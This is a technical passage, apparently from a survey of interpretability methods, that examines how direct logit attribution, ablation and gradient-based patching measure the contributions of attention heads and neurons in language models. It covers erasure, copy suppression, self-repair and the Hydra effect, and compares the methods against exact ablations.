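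This makes results from different studies hard to compare. In Chinchilla, under 1% of the components supplied 80% of the positive contributions. In Oskin's main model, 26% of the components were needed to supply 90% of the positive total. Chinchilla's contributions might be more concentrated, but the Chinchilla study counted each MLP block as a single component, even though a block contains thousands of neurons. The studies also used different thresholds and kinds of prompt.

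Neurons and channels are finer units than blocks and heads, but not necessarily more natural. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces called subcomponents in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained the division so that as few subcomponents as possible would be necessary on any input, even when an adversary chose which of the supposedly unnecessary ones to remove. In the attention layers, a typical subcomponent spans several heads.

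If one computation is spread across six heads, counting by head gives six contributors, where counting by subcomponent might give one. A single head can also take part in several computations, in which case the count by head would be too low. However, Bushnaq and colleagues trained subcomponents to be few in number on each input, so they aren't a neutral standard, and a concentrated result in these units partly reflects that training goal.

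### Confident predictions and failed training runs

Oskin's counts describe confident predictions. He found that the net count falls as the model's confidence in its top token rises, in his own models and in the twelve others. A study that includes predictions with a top probability as low as 0.1 should therefore produce larger counts than one with a minimum of 0.3, even for the same model.

Net counts also vary between training runs. Oskin trained his main design eight times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. Five runs succeeded, with perplexities from 19.0 to 19.7 (lower perplexity means better text prediction). For these runs, he reports median net counts from 45 to 107.

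The worst of the three failed runs, with a perplexity of 39.5, looked perfectly concentrated because its net count was 1, all of it from attention, and removing a single component changed the prediction. Two of the failed runs also had a layer in which the representations of different tokens varied in only one or two independent directions out of 768. A very low count can therefore mean that a model has learned too little to need more components. Oskin reports each model's quality next to its counts for this reason.

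Quality checks do not catch every misleading count. In one of the successful runs, four attention channels near the input wrote almost the same large values at every position. On the paired positions, this run had a net count of one or two, and the net was negative in 39% of pairs. When Oskin subtracted each component's average output before counting, the count rose to 94 and the net was negative in 3% of pairs. Whether this model looks concentrated therefore depends on whether one subtracts the averages first.

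### How averages hide components

A component that matters on only a few tokens can be overlooked when an analyst averages contributions before counting components. Suppose there are 100 prompts, and on each one a different specialist component adds 3.0 to the correct answer. Ten general components add 0.2 each on every prompt. The total on each prompt is 5.0, and reaching 90% of it takes nine components, the specialist and eight of the general ones.

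If the analyst averages over all the prompts first, each general component still scores 0.2, but each specialist scores only 0.03. Reaching 90% of the average net then takes 94 components. The ten general components rank first, although on each prompt one specialist supplies 60% of the net and each general component supplies 4%.

Trained models seem to have many such specialists. In eleven of the outside models, Oskin found that 71–82% of the components in the net counts appeared for only one prediction in the sample. That share would fall in a larger sample, because components would have more chances to reappear, and would probably be lower if all the prompts posed the same task. But it is high enough that averaging over varied text could greatly change both the count and the ranking.

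Averaging can also make an attribution look too concentrated. A component that contributes 0.5 on half the prompts and -0.5 on the other half averages to zero, so it doesn't show up in the average even if it matters to each answer. If many components behave this way, only the few that contribute consistently will show up.

The scoring method in Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, is open to this problem. They used attribution patching to score the connections between components. For each connection, they averaged the estimated effect over prompts and took the absolute value only afterwards:

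score = | average over prompts of (gradient · change in activation) |

In the sentiment task, a connection's score measures its effect on the correct label's lead over the other label. A connection that responds to any emotional word by pushing towards "positive" would help on positive reviews and hurt on negative ones. With equal numbers of each, its score would be close to zero.

Li and colleagues then added up the scores in each layer. They described importance as localised because its normalised entropy across layers was consistently lower than that of the changes in attention after fine-tuning. Corrupting the connections they had selected damaged performance much more than corrupting the same number of random ones, so the selected connections matter. But the score could have left out others whose effects change sign, and including those could make the distribution across layers either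 more or less even.

### From logits to probabilities

All these counts measure contributions to logits, and components that contribute equally to a logit can contribute unequally to a probability. In the earlier Colosseum example, the five "Colosseum" components and the five "country" components contribute equally to the logit of "Italy".

Without any of the contributions, all 61 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, and Italy has a probability of 1.6%. Adding the "Colosseum" group first raises it to 8.8%, and adding the "country" group then raises it to 71.2%. In this order, the "country" group accounts for most of the increase. In the reverse order, the "country" group raises the probability only from 1.6% to 2.0%, and the "Colosseum" group then raises it to 71.2%. Because of the softmax, each group's effect on the probability depends on whether the other has already been added,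 so neither group has a fixed share of the final probability.

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, gets around this by following the order of the layers. Let f(h) be the logit lens's probability for the target token at stream h. The method starts from an average stream and moves through a chosen series of layers. It credits each layer L with the change since the previously chosen layer K:

credit of layer L = f(h_L) − f(h_K)

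The credits sum to exactly the final probability minus the starting one, because every intermediate term cancels. Nguyen derives the method by integrating gradients along a path between the layers, which gives the same differences. Unlike DLA, the method recomputes the normalisation at each layer and includes the softmax.

The credits have the same weakness with early layers as the logit lens. The method assigns credit to layers, and it would need a further rule to divide a layer's credit among heads and neurons.

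The choice of layers affects how concentrated the result looks. Nguyen's example analyzes a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the sentence "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", using layers 12 to 16. Layer 12 receives 0.96 of the probability of "capital". That figure covers everything the model did up to layer 12, so counting earlier layers separately could divide it into many smaller parts.

The layer at which a model appears to settle on a token can also depend on whether changes are counted with their signs. Suppose three successive layers change a token's probability by +0.6, −0.5 and +0.8, for a net rise of 0.9. Nguyen's software locates the settling point by adding up absolute changes. With a threshold of half the total, that rule selects the second layer, which lowers the probability to 0.1. For evaluation, Nguyen prefers a signed rule that requires the running total to reach the threshold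 and stay above it, which selects the third layer. He proposes testing whether ablating the layer this rule selects lowers the token's probability more than ablating other layers.

### What to report with a concentration figure

A statement that ten components account for 90% of an answer is not comparable with another study's figure unless the paper gives the following details:

- **Target:** whether the contributions are to a logit, a logit difference or a probability, which rival tokens the analyst used, and whether the embeddings are included.
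- **Signs and total:** how the analyst ranked the components, which total the percentage refers to, and the sizes of the net, positive and negative totals.
- **Unit:** what counts as one component, how many there are in the model, and whether the analyst subtracted each component's average output.
- **Sample:** how many predictions there were, how the analyst chose them, how confident the model was, and whether counting came before or after averaging.
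- **Model:** how well it predicts text, and how much the figure varies between training runs if more than one exists.

In Oskin's main result, a median of 53 out of 46,080 neurons and attention channels were needed to reach 90% of the net contribution to the predicted token's logit, measured relative to the vocabulary average. The sample was 115 predictions with a top probability of at least 0.3. Oskin counted each prediction separately and used whole outputs, excluding the embeddings. He found opposing contributions with a median of 20 times the net.

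Publishing the signed contributions for each prediction would be better still. Other researchers could then recalculate the figure with a different total or threshold, or combine channels into heads, without rerunning the model.

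## Whether removing a component costs what its contribution predicts

If a head contributes 2.0 to a logit, DLA predicts that removing the head will lower the logit by 2.0. The measured drop is often much smaller. When Oskin removed the top contributors from his 12-layer model, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of their combined contribution.

The gap arises because everything after the removed component computes its output from a changed residual stream. A later component may have been erasing what the head wrote or suppressing the token the head promoted, or it may take over the head's function only once the head is gone. These cases can all produce the same measured loss, but they imply different things about what the head did in the intact model.

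### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components free up space in the residual stream by clearing what earlier ones wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), Janiak, Rager and colleagues looked for such components in GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code. They define an erasing component as one that reads an earlier component's output and writes its negative.

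To track a component's output b through the model, they calculate its projection ratio in another vector a:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

When a is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means that b is still fully present, and a ratio of 0 means that it is gone. When a is another component's output, a negative ratio means that that other component writes in the direction opposite to b.

On 300 samples of training text, the projection ratio of head L0H2's (layer 0, head 2) output in the residual stream stayed near 1 through layer 1, then dropped close to 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 counteracted this output. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of it, with the middle half of cases ranging from 70% to 113%.

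These six heads might have written in that direction regardless of L0H2's output. To check, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their values. After layer 2's attention, 91% of L0H2's output then remained, compared with 12% in the normal run, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote.

DLA projects L0H2's output onto the unembedding as if all of it were still in the residual stream after the last layer. Janiak and colleagues measured contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, comparing L0H2's contribution with that of the erasing heads, counting only the part of their output that depended on L0H2. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's contribution. A full DLA table would include both contributions, so its total would still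 be correct, but reading L0H2's entry alone would be misleading.

The researchers then wrote four prompts to expose the problem, each leading the model to predict a token whose unembedding vector aligns with L0H2's output ("bottom", "State", "Church" and Python's double underscore). For example, DLA gives L0H2 a large contribution to "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times per prompt, its contribution hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of the other heads that DLA ranked highest.

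L0H2 therefore raises the logit for "bottom" relative to the alternative whatever the text is about, so its contribution is no evidence that it computed where the object in the cupboard is. Erasure isn't needed to explain this result, since a head with a constant output would behave the same way even if nothing erased that output. Subtracting each component's average output before computing DLA should remove most of a constant contribution like this. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that spurious contributions average out, and checking DLA against activation patching.

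The study covers one head in one small model, using four prompts chosen to make DLA fail. It shows that erasure can badly distort a single entry, but it doesn't show how often that happens in larger models.

### Suppression that belongs to the mechanism

In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, even though "Mary" is the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this by examining head 10.7 on ordinary text.

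Given "All's fair in love and", the layers before head 10.7 predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. This prediction causes head 10.7 to attend back to "love" and lower its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This behavior is called copy suppression.

The head's weights fit this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten that the head suppresses most. The researchers also used each token's unembedding vector as the input to the head's query, as if the model were predicting that token. For 96% of the vocabulary, the head attended to the same token more than to any other.

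They also measured how much of the head's role copy suppression explains. They stripped out everything else the head does and compared the damage with that from ablating its whole direct effect. The measure of damage was KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another:

share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head ablated)

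The result was 76.9%, averaged over a large sample of web text. The account is unusually complete for a single component, although it doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress strongly or weakly.

On the Mary and John prompts, the name movers produce the answer by raising the logit for "Mary", and head 10.7 lowers that logit in response. This negative contribution helps determine the size of the final logit difference. The same suppression lowers the model's loss on ordinary text. Removing the head's direct effect was enough to turn GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. An analyst who kept only the positive contributors would therefore get the right name but misjudge the model's confidence in it.

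Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, saw a related effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked heads and neurons by sending the answer's unembedding vector backwards through the model, set them all to zero, then restored them in ranked order. With about 0.001% of components restored, the answer's probability exceeded 140% of its normal value. It then fell as they restored opposing components.

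Suppressing a competing word can also help the right answer. In the "love and war" example, head 10.7 might add nothing to the logit of "war" and still make "war" the top prediction by lowering the logit of "love". DLA on the logit of "war" would miss this, but DLA on the logit difference between the two words would show it. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limitation because it attributes a single logit.

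Specialised suppressors like this may be uncommon in ordinary predictions. Oskin looked for them in paired positions. Removing eight of the winner's promoters changed the prediction in 30–72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight of the loser's suppressors made the loser win in only 8–26% of pairs, and Oskin reports that the same would happen for any other token.

### Backup heads and the arithmetic of self-repair

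Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to Mary's lead over John, and a backup head contributes nothing. Removing the first head makes the backup contribute 1.5, so the lead falls by only 0.5, a quarter of what DLA predicted.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the output and the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution:

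self-repair = −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5

McDougall and colleagues traced the self-repair in GPT-2 small by removing the name movers and measuring how each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of it. These heads normally suppress "Mary", and they suppressed it less once the name movers were no longer promoting it.

Backup heads work differently. The name movers' output enters the queries of later heads, so removing the name movers changes how much those heads attend to "Mary", the copied name. Negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less, while backup heads attend to it more and copy it more, and both changes raise Mary's lead.

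The signal that suppresses the backup heads is only partly understood. Removing the direction of Mary's unembedding vector from the changes passed to these heads' queries left most of them responding much as before. The signal must therefore lie mainly in other directions, which a projection onto the unembedding cannot detect.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether self-repair occurs beyond one task in one small model. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer at the final position with that layer's output on other prompts, using 15 replacements per prompt. They then compared every later layer's direct contribution to the top token before and after the replacement.

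For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect a drop at least as large as that contribution, because ablation also deprives later layers of the ablated layer's output. But later layers can compensate. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

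Late MLP layers also responded to the ablation. Several of them lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after an attention layer promoting that token was ablated. This resembles erasure in GELU-4L, a much smaller model. Most of the response came from attention when the ablated layer was early, but almost all of it came from MLP layers when layer 23 of 32 was ablated.

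In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that contributed 2.0 would then lower the logit by about 0.6. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair.

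### Single heads, normalisation and neurons

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample, so Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens of general text. They averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most.

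Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair rarely cancelled the loss completely and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For one head in Pythia-410M, contributions were often large but had no clear relation to how much ablation lowered the logit. Researchers therefore can't use an average such as 70% to correct an ablation result on a particular prompt.

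Some of the repair came from the final normalisation, which enlarges the remaining contributions when a removal lowers σ to σ′. If nothing else changes, and ignoring β, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDLA

Here ΔDLA is the change in the head's contribution, measured with the original σ. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50.

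Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate this effect at 30%, described in one place as a share of the head's direct contribution and in another as a share of the self-repair, and they warn against treating the figure as precise. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, σ fell on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

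Oskin found that in GPT-2 the problem made the ratio of actual to predicted loss negative when measured in raw logits. He recommends instead measuring the difference between the predicted token's logit and the highest logit of any other token.

MLP neurons also did part of the repair. In the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most on a given token had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons can do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens tested.

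However, these neurons differ between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. The researchers also suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons change slightly in ways that largely cancel, so a short list of anti-erasure neurons doesn't fully describe the layer's response.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that models can repair damage that never occurs in normal use because many components refine a running guess at the next token. On this view, a head does a task only if earlier components haven't already done it. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began copying names too. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis probably applies to only some components.

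### Is the repair already present before the ablation?

The original experiments compared the same model with and without a component. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether a later component switches on when the earlier one is removed or always responds in proportion to its input.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal gradually instead. They asked four models from 2024, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the verdict.

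The researchers set these core neurons to values on a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them. At each setting, they measured how much a later unit supported the correct verdict. For most units the result was close to a straight line:

support(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose that own is 0.5 and γ is −2. In the normal model (λ = 1), the unit opposes the verdict by 1.5. When the core neuron's signal is removed (λ = 0), the unit supports the verdict by 0.5. It follows the same rule throughout, although it looks like a backup that has switched on.

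Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning they counteracted the core neurons. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the response at held-out settings with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the Mary and John task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

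The scale also shows why common ablations can give erratic results. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement corresponds to λ = −4, far beyond the value for "false". Setting it to zero on the false statement corresponds to λ = +4, which strengthens the normal signal instead of removing it. Such differences could explain some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair.

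Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They tested one task at one token position, and chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. Their straight-line fits are evidence against a sudden switch within the normal range, but other smooth curves could also fit. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than the earlier 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a head usually does.

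*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports another experiment that fits the idea that opposition is released gradually. It removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and copy suppression weakened, with almost no copy suppression left after the tenth removal. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not produce the backup response, so the backup heads must react to something less direct than the missing output.

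These recent experiments used older models, and self-repair in models from 2025 and 2026 remains largely unmeasured. One indirect clue is that Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, collapsed when Gema and colleagues ablated fifty retrieval heads, so any self-repair that occurred couldn't replace the whole group.

Erasure may be more general than the GELU-4L study could show. Ahmad and colleagues cite work by Patrawala and colleagues showing that layers reduce the effect of the layers next to them.

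### Which measurement is misleading?

If a head contributes 2.0 and removing it costs 0.5, either number could mislead. Which one does depends on what the later component was doing before the ablation. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate erasure from self-repair, and the worked example can show the same distinction:

| | Later component erases | Later component backs up |
|---|---|---|
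| Head's contribution | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Later component's contribution | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total in the intact model | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Later component's contribution after the head is removed | 0 | 1.5 |
| Loss from removing the head | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing only the later component | −1.5 (a gain) | 0 |
| Loss from removing both | 0.5 | 2.0 |

When a head has a backup, ablation understates the head's contribution in the intact model. The head supplied the whole 2.0, and the backup did nothing until the experimenter intervened. The measured loss of 0.5 shows only that the model can do without the head.

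With erasure, the head's DLA score is the misleading number. The head wrote 2.0, but only 0.5 of it survived in the intact model, and ablation correctly gives 0.5. An analyst can avoid the error by noticing the eraser, which appears in the same DLA table with −1.5, but could miss it if the erasure is spread over many heads or neurons.

Removing both components distinguishes an eraser from a backup, because the loss is 0.5 with an eraser and 2.0 with a backup. Removing the head while holding the later component at its original output would give a loss of 2.0 in both cases, since this measures only the head's direct contribution.

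Real components can do both. In the example with γ = −2, the unit's support rises by 2.0 when the signal disappears. Of that, 1.5 comes from removing opposition that was present in the intact model, and 0.5 is new support. Calling the whole change self-repair would overstate how much of it happened only because of the ablation.

The problem may be less serious for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher usually only needs to know whether a component matters. A few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so an important head will usually stand out even if later components make up for half of its loss. But a head with a nearly complete backup can still look unimportant, and components near the cut-off can be misclassified.

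## Whether patching and gradient methods recover the earlier layers

An experimenter can measure an early component's effect by patching its activation and rerunning the model, but each component needs its own run. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, *AtP* counts about 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, one for each neuron at each position. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each one, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Unlike DLA, it includes effects that pass through later components, but its estimates of those effects can be badly wrong.

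### DLA as one term of a gradient

Let m be the output measure, such as Mary's logit minus John's. Let z be an activation on the original prompt and z′ the same activation on a contrast prompt. Instead of replacing z with z′ and rerunning the model, attribution patching draws a straight line:

estimated change in m = (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z

The gradient ∂m/∂z gives the rate at which m changes with each entry of z, measured on the original prompt.

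To compare this with DLA, take z to be c, the output of a head or MLP block at the final position. The model adds c to the final stream h, and later components also read c and change what they write. Write g for the gradient of m with respect to h, and cₖ for the output of a later component k at the final position. The gradient then splits into two parts:

∂m/∂c = g + Σₖ (∂cₖ/∂c)ᵀ g

The first g is the path straight to the output. The sum covers all paths that pass through at least one later component.

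If we drop the sum, hold σ fixed, and use zero as the value of c on the contrast prompt, the estimate becomes −c · g, which is the DLA formula for a logit difference with the sign reversed. The sign differs because DLA measures what a component adds, whereas patching measures what changes when its output is replaced. Apart from the sign, DLA is therefore attribution patching with a zero baseline, a frozen normalisation and no indirect paths. Using the component's average output as the baseline instead of zero gives DLA with the averages subtracted.

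With σ fixed, the direct path is linear, so the first term is exact. The sum is an approximation because later heads and MLP blocks are nonlinear. In the two-step toy model, the late head is linear, so the gradient correctly predicts a drop of 3 from removing the early head. If the late head's output does not depend on its input, the gradient predicts no change. The gradient therefore distinguishes two models that have the same DLA table.

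At earlier positions there is no direct term, so attribution patching's estimates for the duplicate-token and induction heads come only from the sum of indirect terms. Their accuracy depends entirely on how well a linear approximation describes the later layers.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to the connections between components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, score the connection from component u to component v as

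score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here L is the output measure with its sign reversed, so lower is better. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. For connections that end at the output, the score is the direct term measured against a contrast prompt. The scores for the other connections give information that DLA doesn't.

### When the slope is flat

A sigmoid function, S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At x = 8 its value is 0.9997 and its slope is 0.000335. If the contrast prompt moves x to 0, the gradient predicts a change of

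(0 − 8) × 0.000335 ≈ −0.003

The true change is 0.5 − 0.9997, or about −0.5, which is nearly 190 times the predicted change. Starting from the other prompt gives an overestimate instead. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so a move to 8 has a predicted effect of +2.0, but the true effect is +0.5.

Attention heads can saturate in this way. If only one key changes, the attention weight on that position is a sigmoid of its dot product with the query. Suppose a head puts almost all its attention on "Mary", and the contrast prompt would shift that attention towards "John". The gradient with respect to the head's query is close to zero, so any earlier component that works by changing that query also gets too low a score. S-inhibition heads work by changing queries, so gradient methods can miss them, though for a different reason than DLA does.

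Averaging the slope over the whole path gives the correct change in the example. Between 0 and 8 the average slope is 0.0625, and −8 times that is −0.5, the true change. This always works for a function of one variable, because integrating its slope gives the change in the function. In practice, software samples the slope at a few points. At 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8, the slopes average 0.0375 and the estimate is −0.30. Fifty evenly spaced points give −0.48.

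Hanna and colleagues build this idea into EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They blend the token embeddings of the original and contrast prompts in m steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), measured at blend k of m

They used five steps. They then chose circuits by these scores on six simple tasks in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the model's performance each circuit kept.

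In the subject–verb agreement task ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), a flat gradient led EAP to give too low a score to the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which the circuit can't work without. EAP also selected many heads without selecting any of their inputs, and the researchers then pruned these heads. With 100 or 200 connections allowed, pruning left nothing, and EAP found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. EAP-IG gave the connection to the first MLP block a high score and avoided the problem.

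Hanna and colleagues report smaller gains elsewhere. On the Mary and John task, circuits from either gradient method levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits from real patching scores passed 0.8. EAP-IG also didn't consistently reduce the error in individual scores, although its scores correlated better with real patching on every task. A likely reason is that EAP-IG moves the embeddings of the whole prompt at once while scoring a single connection, which the guarantee from the one-variable example doesn't cover.

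*AtP* proposes a narrower fix as part of a method called AtP\*. The method combines each query from the contrast run with the keys from the original run and computes the new attention weights exactly. It then uses a gradient to estimate how the change in weights affects the output. It handles keys similarly. In the sigmoid example, the exact step gives the true value of −0.5 instead of the estimate of −0.003. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two more forward passes.

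The researchers tested the fix on Pythia-12B with a prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing. Many of the components that plain attribution patching had wrongly ranked low were queries and keys whose attention changed a lot between the prompts, and the fix accounted for most of the improvement for attention. It does not help with MLP neurons, which can also saturate.

### When two paths cancel

Self-repair and erasure create another problem for gradient methods. They make a component's direct and indirect effects partly cancel, so a moderate error in estimating one can hide the total effect. Suppose patching a neuron removes 2.0 of direct support for "Mary" and later components restore 1.6, for a total effect of −0.4. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, it gives 2.0 instead of 1.6, and the neuron's score is zero.

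AtP\* handles this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the scores. Suppose the model has ten layers and all the compensation comes from one of them. Blocking that layer gives the neuron a score of −2.0, and the other nine passes give zero. The method divides the total by nine instead of ten because blocking the neuron's own layer removes its score. The result is 0.22, which is an inaccurate estimate of 0.4 but is large enough that the neuron no longer looks irrelevant.

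The evidence that cancellation happens in practice is suggestive but limited. *AtP* reports the ratio of direct to total effect for the three worst-missed neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B. These ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation, and a purely direct score would overstate those neurons' effects by factors of more than five and twelve. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel. GradDrop helped less in averages over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a pair.

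These failures matter more than false alarms because analysts usually patch the top-ranked components, which reveals any scores that are too high, but don't patch components with scores near zero. As a check, *AtP* describes patching random subsets of the low-ranked components. If subsets that include a given component have the same average effect as those that don't, its own effect is probably small. With enough samples, this gives an upper limit on the effects the ranking has missed, provided that effects roughly add up.

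Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It multiplies the difference between the two runs by coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of the gradient. LRP is a family of methods that pass a score backwards using a fixed rule for each kind of layer. One rule replaces the slope of an activation function f with the ratio f(x)/x. Jantsch and colleagues use the same ratio for gated neurons in their target propagation method.

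GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, shows why this can help. At x = −0.75 its output is −0.17 and its slope is almost zero, so a gradient predicts almost no change if x moves to 0. The ratio of output to input is 0.227, and multiplying it by 0.75 gives the true change of +0.17. However, the rule is exact only for a move to zero, and only if the function is zero there. If the input to a sigmoid moves from 8 to 0, the rule predicts a change of −1.0, but the true change is −0.5. Chen and colleagues object to the LRP family more generally because different rules produce different scores and nothing determines which rule is right.

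### A comparison on medical codes

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, compares DLA and gradients with exact ablations of every head in Qwen3-14B. The model reads a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, reasons in text, and writes the codes one character at a time. In N18.9, for example, the first letter selects a broad clinical area, which the paper calls a chapter. The output measure is a logit difference with many rivals:

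margin = logit(character written) − ln Σ exp(logit of each rival character)

A head's exact effect is the drop in this margin when its average output replaces its actual output at that position. The gradient method estimates this drop. For one summary, Saha Roy chose ten places where the model picks a chapter letter and, at each place, ablated all 1,600 heads one at a time.

| Method | Correlation with exact effect, all heads | Share of the exact top 20's effect found by the method's top 20 |
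|---|---|---|
| DLA | about 0 (−0.11 to +0.07) | not reported |
| One gradient, paths through later attention cut | 0.36 | 48% |
| One gradient, all paths | 0.84 | 92% |
| Integrated gradients, paths through later attention cut | 0.22 | 29% |
| Integrated gradients, all paths | 0.63 | not reported |

The rows with missing paths come from a bug. To collect gradients, the code disconnected the head outputs in every attention layer from the computations that produced them. A gradient could then reach a head along the residual stream, but not through a later head's queries, keys or values. Saha Roy noticed the bug when a later analysis gave scores of exactly zero at positions other than the last.

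The most informative comparison is between the two single-gradient rows, which use the same model, heads and decisions. Restoring the paths through later attention raises the correlation from 0.36 to 0.84. So for these decisions, much of what a direct score leaves out runs through later attention heads, though this result comes from only one summary and ten decisions.

Saha Roy also reports a median correlation of −0.32 between DLA and first-order attribution (the single-gradient method) in the full run over 100 reasoning traces. This is much weaker evidence against DLA because the full run used the faulty gradient, whose estimates correlated only 0.36 with the exact effects in the self-test.

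The sign of the −0.32 correlation is also ambiguous, because the paper does not state which sign convention it uses. For a head that supports the decision, DLA is positive, but the paper's formula for first-order attribution, as printed, is negative because it gives the change in the margin after ablation. The negative correlation could therefore mean partial agreement, unless Saha Roy reversed one of the signs before computing it.

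Neither convention gives the correlation expected if only the direct path had remained. The faulty gradient would then have been DLA with averages subtracted and the sign reversed, apart from normalisation, by the derivation above. If subtracting the averages made little difference, the correlation should have been close to −1, or to +1 with the signs aligned. The paper calls the remainder the direct path, but the fault affected only attention layers, so paths through later MLP blocks probably remained too. Those paths, or the subtracted averages, could explain why the two scores diverge.

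The near-zero correlation in the table has neither problem, since it compares DLA with exact ablations. But DLA did better in a larger test by Saha Roy, which covered 1,959 places where a code first differs from a similar one mentioned earlier, such as the 9 in N18.9 after N18.1. DLA had a median rank correlation with exact effects of 0.40 within each decision, and 0.34 when pooled across heads. First-order attribution reached 0.69 and 0.77, but the comparison favored it because it was also used to select the heads to ablate.

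The difference is probably due to where the important heads are. For chapter letters, 24 of the top 40 heads are in layers 24 to 31 of a model with layers 0 to 39, so many later components can respond to them. For the similar-code decisions, the two heads with the largest exact effects are both in the last layer, layer 39. DLA ranked these two in the right order, while first-order attribution reversed them.

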